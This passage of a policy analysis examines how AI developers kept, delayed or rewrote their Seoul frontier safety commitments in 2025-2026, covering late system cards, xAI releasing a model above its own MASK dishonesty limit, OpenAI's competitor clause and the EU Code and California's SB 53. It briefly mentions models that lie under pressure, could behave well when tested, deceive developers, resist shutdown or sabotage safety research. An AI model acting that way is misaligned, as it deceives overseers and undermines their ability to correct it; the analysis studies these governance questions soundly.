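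According to METR's more neutral comparison from March 2025, the first editions of Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks contained no capability thresholds, and those of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI had no conditions for halting development or deployment. The Seoul text allows thresholds based on other measures, such as estimates of risk, so a missing capability threshold does not prove a breach. A missing halt condition is harder to excuse, because paragraph IV asks for one. Cohere's framework is the furthest from what the pledge describes, because it deals more with risks to Cohere's business customers, such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, than with catastrophes.

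In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. They acknowledge that the scale is harsh for a young field. Still, a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything. More important for a pledge, many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" about steps as serious as a pause, and an outsider would struggle to establish whether a company had kept such a commitment.

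### American signatories and the rest

Signatories outside the United States did no better than American ones at publishing frameworks by the February 2025 deadline, however one counts, even though their governments had not changed course as Washington had. If companies publish frameworks because their home government wants them to, the signatories outside the United States should have done better.

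| Way of counting | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by 10 February 2025 | 7 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Framework by December 2025 | 9 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| By December 2025, counting IBM's and Samsung's documents | 10 of 11 | 4 of 9 |
| By the deadline, without the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul | 4 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| By the deadline, also without the four companies that joined in February 2025 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 7 |

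The American companies' large lead in the first three rows is misleading, as the last two rows show. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. The companies that joined in February 2025 had almost no time to write one, though one of them, Magic, already had a framework. Without these seven companies, three of the six remaining American companies published a framework by the deadline, compared with three of the seven remaining companies from other countries. If Zhipu is also left out, because China's government never signed the Seoul statements, the two groups are equal at three of six each.

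The comparison counts against the idea that the home government's attitude decided who published, though it does not show that American companies took the pledge more seriously. Differences between companies with the same home government are further evidence against that idea. In South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, Naver published a framework, while Samsung produced one only for on-device AI. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. France hosted the summit that served as the deadline, but the only French signatory, Mistral, published nothing.

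Mistral's record had not obviously improved by July 2026. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's index that month, with 0.33 points against Anthropic's 2.66, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The index covers much more than safety frameworks. Mistral replied that the index did not suit its approach to developing models.

These counts support only tentative conclusions. The American signatories are generally larger and closer to the frontier, so they have more staff to write such documents and more reason to fear embarrassment if they don't. Dropping the three early publishers only partly corrects for this. The numbers are also so small that if one more company outside the US had met the deadline, the order in the table's last row would be reversed.

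The February result also mostly reflects decisions that companies made under Biden, because the government changed only three weeks before the deadline and a framework takes months to prepare. The months after February are a better test on timing, but by then nearly every American signatory that was ever likely to publish had done so. Only four had no final framework at the deadline, and two of those published one soon after, so these figures could reflect little of any harm from Washington's change of course.

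It is also unclear how much the other governments supported the pledges. A government can refrain from attacking a pledge without ever asking its companies about it. Mistral may therefore not have been defying a government that wanted a framework when it failed to publish one. The record shows only that American companies could publish without their government's encouragement, and that a company could fail to publish even when its government had not turned away from the pledges.

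### The Chinese companies and their pledge at home

None of China's three signatories published a framework by the deadline, or by the end of 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI have the excuse that they joined three days before the deadline, but Zhipu had signed in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that five other signatories also failed to publish, so the problem is not specific to China. However, China is the only country with more than one signatory where none published.

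In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a separate pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the safety of models before making them public, to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming, and to set up ways to manage vulnerabilities. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired this pledge because some of the wording is so similar. He counts sixteen of the companies as new to such promises, which implies that the seventeenth was Zhipu, then the only Chinese company in the Seoul group.

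The most important difference between the two pledges here is that the Chinese commitments have no red lines, while the Seoul commitments are built around red lines and what a company will do on reaching them. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure and, unlike the Seoul text, has a specific line on open-source models.

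The Chinese pledge also had a kind of official backing that the Seoul commitments lacked in China. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. Earlier recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance had laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore had good reason to treat the domestic promises as a preview of regulation, much as American companies could with theirs in 2023.

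This complicates comparing companies by home country. Zhipu and its peers did not publish the frameworks required by the Seoul commitments, but their own government had not asked for them. Their record fits the theory that companies do what their home government wants and little more. In January 2025 Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the commitments and publish frameworks alongside Western ones, but although two more signed, no frameworks followed.

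The domestic pledge moved slightly closer to the Seoul commitments during 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes a July update, signed by five more companies, that called for stronger assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields". The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a model framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks, including biological threats and loss of control. This gave Chinese developers a domestic template for the document that the three Seoul signatories had promised to publish.

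Despite official backing, Chinese developers disclosed little about their safety testing. Concordia AI found that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers it surveyed had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but did not release the results.

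## How companies kept and rewrote their promises during 2025

Publishing a safety framework was easy for the signatories, but reporting on every new model is harder because a company that waits for its safety report may launch after its rivals. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released at least one product before publishing its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that companies publish with a model. All three also rewrote their safety frameworks. These lapses came after Trump took office, but companies had kept their promises unevenly under Biden too.

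### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the 2023 White House commitments, using what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, three weeks before Biden left office. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the White House text, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest.

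The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months earlier, came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments fit the first group's existing business practices better. If so, the pledge explains less of that group's good scores.

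Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The higher one must be a mistake, because the average cannot exceed 21% when eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. Companies averaged 34% on the next weakest commitment, rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information about risks with the government, through their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. Watermarking had the best average, 92%, but many companies passed only because they made no models that generate sound or images.

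The scores cover only what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments required them to disclose anything. A company could guard its weights well and have good security reasons for not describing how. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence, which does not show that the company broke its promise. The researchers were generous in other respects. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

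The scores stop at the end of 2024, so they cannot show the effect of the change of government. Even under the government that had asked for the promises, the average company could show that it had kept only about half of what it promised. A lapse in 2025 therefore does not by itself show that a company was reacting to Trump.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most public dispute over the Seoul commitments in 2025 was about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google described the model as its most capable yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so promises about frontier models almost certainly applied to it. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, write that Google appeared to be breaking three sets of promises: the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, and the Seoul commitments.

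PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by a group that campaigns to pause AI development, and an article in TIME give the main dates:

- **25 March 2025:** Google released the model to the public as "experimental", without a system card. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
- **3 April:** Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was experimental. She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch.
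- **16 April:** Google published a short card, 22 days after the release. It did not mention outside testing.
- **28 April:** Google added a 17-page document with detailed results. It concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.
- **29 August:** About sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments.

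In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the parliamentarians based their accusation mainly on paragraph VIII, in which companies agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help assess their models. They pointed out that Google had refused to tell journalists whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers for each release.

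Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that the institute and other outside testers had checked the model. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said it had given the model to the institute only after the release on 25 March.

PauseAI says Google broke the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly broke paragraph VIII. That distinction seems right. Google says it ran its own tests before the release, and the Seoul text requires outside evaluations only where appropriate. The text also sets no deadline for reporting on a model, so publishing a model card 22 days late does not clearly break it. Paragraph VIII does require companies to answer whether governments took part, even if none did, and Google gave no answer for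 five months. The breach was small, and Google could have avoided it by answering in one sentence in April.

Google's explanation for the late model card is weak. If "experimental" releases do not count as deployment, a company can give a frontier model to hundreds of millions of people and delay its safety report for as long as it calls the model experimental.

The British government, which had helped launch the Seoul commitments, did not take a position on the dispute. In July, before the letter, Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, answered a parliamentary question that sought the government's assessment of Google's compliance. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest safety framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google: Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a record of parliamentary answers. She did not say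 whether the release was a breach, although her department runs the AI Security Institute and so was unusually well placed to know what testing had taken place.

The change of course in Washington may have contributed to this caution. TIME mentions reports from February 2025 that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. If those reports are right, a home government that stops supporting a pledge can also make other governments less willing to enforce it.

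Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group chose Google because DeepMind's headquarters are nearby, in London. Other companies had similar or worse records. Nolan (2025) points out in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini.

### OpenAI's late and missing reports

In February 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that does research tasks for users, and published the system card 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the release. In April, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing safety findings "with each frontier model release" and, despite the delay, gave Deep Research as an example of having done so.

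OpenAI chose not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, which it released in April. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This is a better defence than Google's, since the Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most capable ones. But that definition also lets a company with one leading model release slightly less capable ones without reporting on them, and the company itself decides which models are exempt.

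OpenAI published safety reports more promptly later in the year. According to TIME, GPT-5 and other recent products had reports on the day of release, unlike Deep Research. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent, although it still judged every major company's safety strategy inadequate. OpenAI's improvement is some evidence against the idea that Washington's indifference was steadily eroding the pledges.

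### xAI's framework and Grok 4

xAI had the worst record of the three. The file name of xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) carries the date of the Seoul deadline, 10 February 2025, but xAI had not yet chosen its thresholds. For a test of practical virology skills, it gave the limit as "X%", with 15% as an example. The best language models of January 2025 already scored 35.4% on that test, and expert virologists scored 22.1%. A limit of 15% would therefore have required a less capable model or safeguards that blocked many correct answers.

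xAI planned to update the draft within three months, which would have been in May. It dated the final version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), 20 August.

In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted the absence on 10 July. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that a week later xAI still had not answered questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, so its Seoul pledge was its main public promise to report on its models. It published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the release, on the same day as its framework.

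xAI's delay mattered more than Google's because of what the card contained. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, explains that xAI considered Grok 4 highly capable in biology and chemistry and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse, but that the model had no meaningful safeguards when xAI released it in July. If both claims are correct, xAI sold the model for weeks without protection that xAI itself considered necessary. Paragraph IV of the Seoul text is supposed to prevent this. After xAI published the card, the blogger found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, though it refused about a week later.

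xAI then exceeded one of its new thresholds within about a week. The framework allows xAI to deploy a system only if it is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test called MASK. In one of the test's examples, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks the model the same question without the marketing role. If the two answers contradict each other, the first counts as a lie. Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, and xAI released it anyway.

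In the system card, xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be sensible reasons for a different limit, but the framework has no exception for weaker or specialised models. xAI did not acknowledge that it had exceeded its limit.

The blogger considers the MASK threshold nearly meaningless as protection against a model escaping human control, because the test measures whether a model lies under pressure from its instructions, and a scheming model could behave well while being tested. The objection is fair, but the release is still the clearest broken promise of 2025. Outsiders could detect it only because xAI had committed to a number and published the result. Companies with vaguer thresholds may have done the same thing unnoticed.

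xAI also made its account of outside testing less informative. The first version of the Grok 4 card stated that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model's hacking abilities. By 22 August xAI had removed the institute's name without announcing the change, although it kept the claim that "third-party testing" showed the abilities to be below those of a human professional. Whatever the reason, the deletion runs against paragraph VIII.

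xAI's reporting remained irregular in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, covers malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities. In July, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*, the company released its next major model with no card at all.

### Anthropic's website

By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from the web page where it tracked its voluntary promises. It had not announced the change, but the Midas Project noticed it. Anthropic then told TechCrunch that it remained committed to the promises, that the page still reflected its work on them, and that it would add a section showing where its work matched them.

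The removal looked political because it came six weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and a company wanting to avoid the new government's attention might well have deleted a list with Biden's name on it. But Anthropic did not give that reason, and it reaffirmed the pledge within days when asked. It therefore passes the test of standing, though the evidence is a short statement to a journalist.

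### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a list of changes, which makes the two versions fairly easy to compare.

| Subject | December 2023 version | April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Main categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
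| Condition for release | Medium or lower after safeguards | At High, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks |
| Condition for further development | High or lower after safeguards | At Critical, the same standard during development; OpenAI halts until it has specified suitable safeguards |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own, under conditions |

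Removing the two lower levels changed little, because nothing had depended on them in practice. The new condition for release matters more. Under the old version, OpenAI repeated its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on and looked at the score. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately, including how well it resists attempts to get round it. This is probably better science, because a model can refuse every question on a fixed test and still help someone who phrases the request cleverly. But an outsider could check a score more easily than a judgement that safeguards minimise the risk "sufficiently".

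Several changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI now writes a separate report on the safeguards for any model that reaches High, and promises to publish information about them. It must also protect against misbehaviour by a model at High in cybersecurity before using that model on a large scale internally, so the rules can now apply before a public launch. The biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This prevents each new model from seeming harmless because it is only slightly more helpful than the last.

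Other changes narrowed the framework. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to a list of subjects for further research. Those subjects have no High or Critical thresholds, so they cannot trigger the main safeguards. OpenAI said it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information, and that the threat from self-copying models is not yet understood well enough.

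OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it said persuasion does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also argued that society as a whole has to deal with much of the problem, and said it would continue to restrict political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations.

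OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework does not break the Seoul text, which lets each company decide which risks are severe. But OpenAI no longer has to hold a model back, however persuasive it is. The remaining restrictions mostly limit customers rather than OpenAI itself. Other signatories went the opposite way. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September, and xAI tests for it under its framework of December 2025. So the state of the science did not force OpenAI's decision, although companies can reasonably disagree about a risk that is so hard to measure.

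### The competitor clause and paragraph IV

The most disputed addition in April was a competitor clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that field. It must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says the last two conditions are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

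In paragraph IV of the Seoul text, companies promise to stop if the remaining risk would exceed the threshold, and the paragraph contains no such exception. Whether OpenAI's clause is compatible with that promise depends on how one measures the risk from a model.

Suppose releasing a model with light safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 5 in 1,000, and OpenAI's limit is 1 in 1,000. OpenAI would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Attackers can now use the rival's model, so releasing OpenAI's with light safeguards would add only 0.2 in 1,000. OpenAI could then do so and keep its promise if the limit applies to the risk the model adds, but not if it applies to what the model could do in the wrong hands, since the model is as dangerous as before.

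OpenAI argues for measuring added risk on the grounds that a safeguard is a burden with no benefit once it no longer prevents any harm. If a careful company holds back alone, its customers move to a careless competitor and the public is no safer. The Seoul text partly supports this view, since it allows companies to define thresholds by estimates of risk or other factors.

A critic can answer that the promise was supposed to bind in this situation, since nobody needs a pledge to refrain from something that no rival is doing. Also, if ten developers each decide that adding 0.2 in 1,000 is not meaningful, together they add 2 in 1,000, twice the limit in the example. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer requires it to be only slightly more careful than the most careless company. If every developer had the same clause, one reckless release could lower safeguards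 across the industry.

The critic has the better argument about the purpose of paragraph IV, though a breach of its wording is harder to show. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do and sets the required safeguards in advance. Lowering those safeguards after a rival's release would therefore change the limit when it became inconvenient, rather than apply a limit that had always been based on added risk. But OpenAI could cite the Seoul text's revision clause, since it has promised to announce any such change publicly.

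The conditions do constrain OpenAI, especially the public announcement, which gives critics and rivals a chance to respond. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The committee cannot block a release, but OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

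A less noticed passage also lets OpenAI take rivals' behaviour into account. When the advisory group considers whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, one factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. None of the competitor clause's conditions apply to this assessment, so OpenAI could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already available, without ever announcing the adjustment.

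OpenAI announced no use of the competitor clause in 2025, so as far as the public knows, the clause did not lower any safeguards that year. A stronger test is how OpenAI applied the framework to its much more capable 2026 models.

### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025, on 4 February and 22 September. Version 3.0, the September revision, was still in force in December, when METR compared companies' frameworks.

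Both 2025 versions added protections. The first framework, from May 2024, dealt mainly with people who misuse a model. In February, Google DeepMind added an approach to models that might deceive their developers, including automated monitoring of a model's reasoning, and recommended a level of security for the weights at each threshold. The September version introduced the threshold for harmful manipulation and covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to correct them or shut them down. It also extended safety reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company, where an advanced model could speed up AI research without being released to the public.

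In the February version, Google DeepMind also said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some safeguards do society much less good if only one company applies them. This reasoning is reasonable for securing model weights, since protecting one company's weights prevents little harm if thieves can take an equally capable model from a less careful company.

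However, the passage is a weaker promise than OpenAI's competitor clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm what the rival did, announce its own change and stay ahead of the rival's safeguards. Google DeepMind attached no such conditions, and its wording could justify not adopting its own protocols simply because similar ones don't exist elsewhere. The framework now covers more risks but commits the company less firmly to act on them. Whether it is weaker overall depends on whether Google ever uses the exception.

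Anthropic's framework had contained a comparable provision since October 2024, before Trump won the election. So companies were already reserving the right to respond to careless rivals while their home government still supported the Seoul commitments. Their worry about those rivals came before Trump's policies, though the policies may have made it less likely that a law would restrain them.

### The reasons the companies gave

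| Date in 2025 | What the company did | Its stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google DeepMind revised its framework | Experience and work with experts; some safeguards need wide adoption | Science, rivals |
| March | Anthropic removed the White House list from its website | None for the removal; it said the promises still stood | None |
| March to April | Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card late | The release was "experimental" | Scope of the promise |
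| April | OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1 | It was "not a frontier model" | Scope of the promise |
| April | OpenAI revised its framework | Faster releases, more capable models and experience; rivals, for the competitor clause | Science, rivals |
| August | xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 above its own limit | The model was weaker and mainly for programming | Scope of the promise |
| September | Google DeepMind revised its framework again | Lessons from using it and advice from experts | Science |

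No company in the table cited the Trump administration. This is weak evidence about their motives, since a company that relaxed a promise because the US government no longer cared would have little reason to admit it. Nolan and Kahn suggested that political changes and growing rivalry might be leading companies to retreat from their commitments. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute attributed the retreat mostly to pressure to be first, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology to a "competitive rush to dominate the field".

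Competition is the better supported of the two explanations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote it into their frameworks, and Google announced that it wanted Gemini 2.5 Pro in more people's hands "asap". Competition can also explain why companies tightened some rules and loosened others in the same documents. A company loses relatively little by adding reports and risk categories if its rivals do less, but it could lose the market by keeping a promise to hold back a finished model. The two explanations overlap, because a government that rules out regulation leaves companies with no assurance that their rivals will face the same limits. Anthropic gave its rivals' progress much more weight in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment.

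xAI made the year's last revision on 30 December, when it replaced its four-month-old framework. The new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states in its opening paragraphs that it complies with SB 53, California's new law on frontier AI.

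## Laws that turned parts of the pledges into duties, 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2025, American companies had little reason to expect a federal law on frontier AI, but they had to prepare for two other laws. The European Union's AI Act had applied to general-purpose models since August, and California's SB 53 was about to take effect. Both overlap heavily with the Seoul commitments, but neither comes from the companies' home government as the Seoul text defines it, since the EU is foreign and California is a state. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53 in September 2025, called it a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

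### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are roughly what the Seoul text calls severe risks. It applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Independent experts wrote the EU Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to explain how a company can meet this duty.

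Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

The chapter on safety and security is the closest to the Seoul commitments. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, which meant 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on this chapter, shows what a company has to do. The company must divide each of four named risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation)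 into tiers. It must also set an acceptable level of risk, and continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the risk is within that level. Finally, it must give outside evaluators access to the model, with some exceptions, and report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity.

The public sees less than the Seoul text promised. Companies send their reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary.

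These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

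### Who signed the Code

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories accepted the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Seven of the nine are American. They signed although the US administration criticised the Code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

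The companies' signatures are better evidence of how much influence the home government has than the safety frameworks of February 2025, because Washington objected to this document itself. But the companies had practical reasons to sign and were not defying their government on principle. They wanted to sell in Europe, the Act applied to them whether they signed or not, and Bertuzzi expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

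IBM and Mistral both signed the Code, though neither had published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Their duties under the safety chapter depend on whether they offer a model above the computing limit.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It rejected the chapters that apply to every provider and accepted the one that most resembles its Seoul pledge.

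Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had chosen "the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google shared the concern about innovation but signed anyway. Meta objected to European regulation, and had published its own safety framework only five months earlier. By refusing, it avoided the Code's specific commitments, including the one on halting development, but not the Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk.

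### SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European limit, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public.

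A large frontier developer must also:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played, no later than the day it releases a model
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
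- publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- refrain from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law

The protection for staff matters most for promises that outsiders cannot check, such as a promise to stop a training run.

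Several of the lapses of 2025 would probably have been illegal under these rules. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release, and SB 53 allows no delay. The law exempts models shared mainly for testing, but Google could hardly have claimed that exemption for a model it had opened to hundreds of millions of users. xAI failed to comply with its own framework when it released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate above the limit it had set. In July 2026, after the law took effect, xAI released Grok 4.5 without a system card. That looks like a breach unless xAI published the same information elsewhere.

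SB 53 is much less strict about what a framework contains. The invented company Tarn Labs could still have raised its risk threshold from a twofold to a fivefold increase, as long as it published a justification within 30 days. Only its last release, which exceeded the new threshold, would have violated the law.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. That is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, the year before.

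### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the Californian model but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. Illinois lawmakers took up their own frontier AI bill, SB 315.

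### What the laws took over and what they left out

| Seoul paragraph | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | Full assessment before release, lighter tests during development | Assessment under the company's own framework; summary published by release |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Tiers for four named risks; the company decides what is acceptable | The company defines its own thresholds |
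| III. Explain how to keep risks within them | Safety and security measures for each tier | The framework describes the measures |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy if no mitigation suffices | Continue development, sale or use only if the company judges the risk acceptable | No such duty, unless the company's framework contains one |
| V. Keep investing and follow new standards | State-of-the-art framework, reviewed at least yearly | Framework reviewed at least yearly; the company explains how it uses standards |
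| VI. Assign responsibility and resources | Similar | Internal governance; protection for staff who report dangers |
| VII. Report publicly | Reports to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Framework and model reports on the company's website, with redactions |
| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | The company states how far outsiders took part |

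The most important gap concerns Paragraph IV. No statute in the table's last column, or in New York, forbids a company from developing a model it cannot make safe. The EU Code contains such a commitment, covering both development and release, but the Code is voluntary. A company can leave it and try to show in another way that it complies with the Act. Under the Code, the company still judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable.

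SB 53 can make a pause commitment binding only if the company writes one into its framework. This gives companies a reason to leave it out, since the law does not require the commitment and they can now be fined for breaking it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and so broke the law.

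OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in tests or in the judgement of OpenAI's own experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model.

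The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show that its model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous at all.

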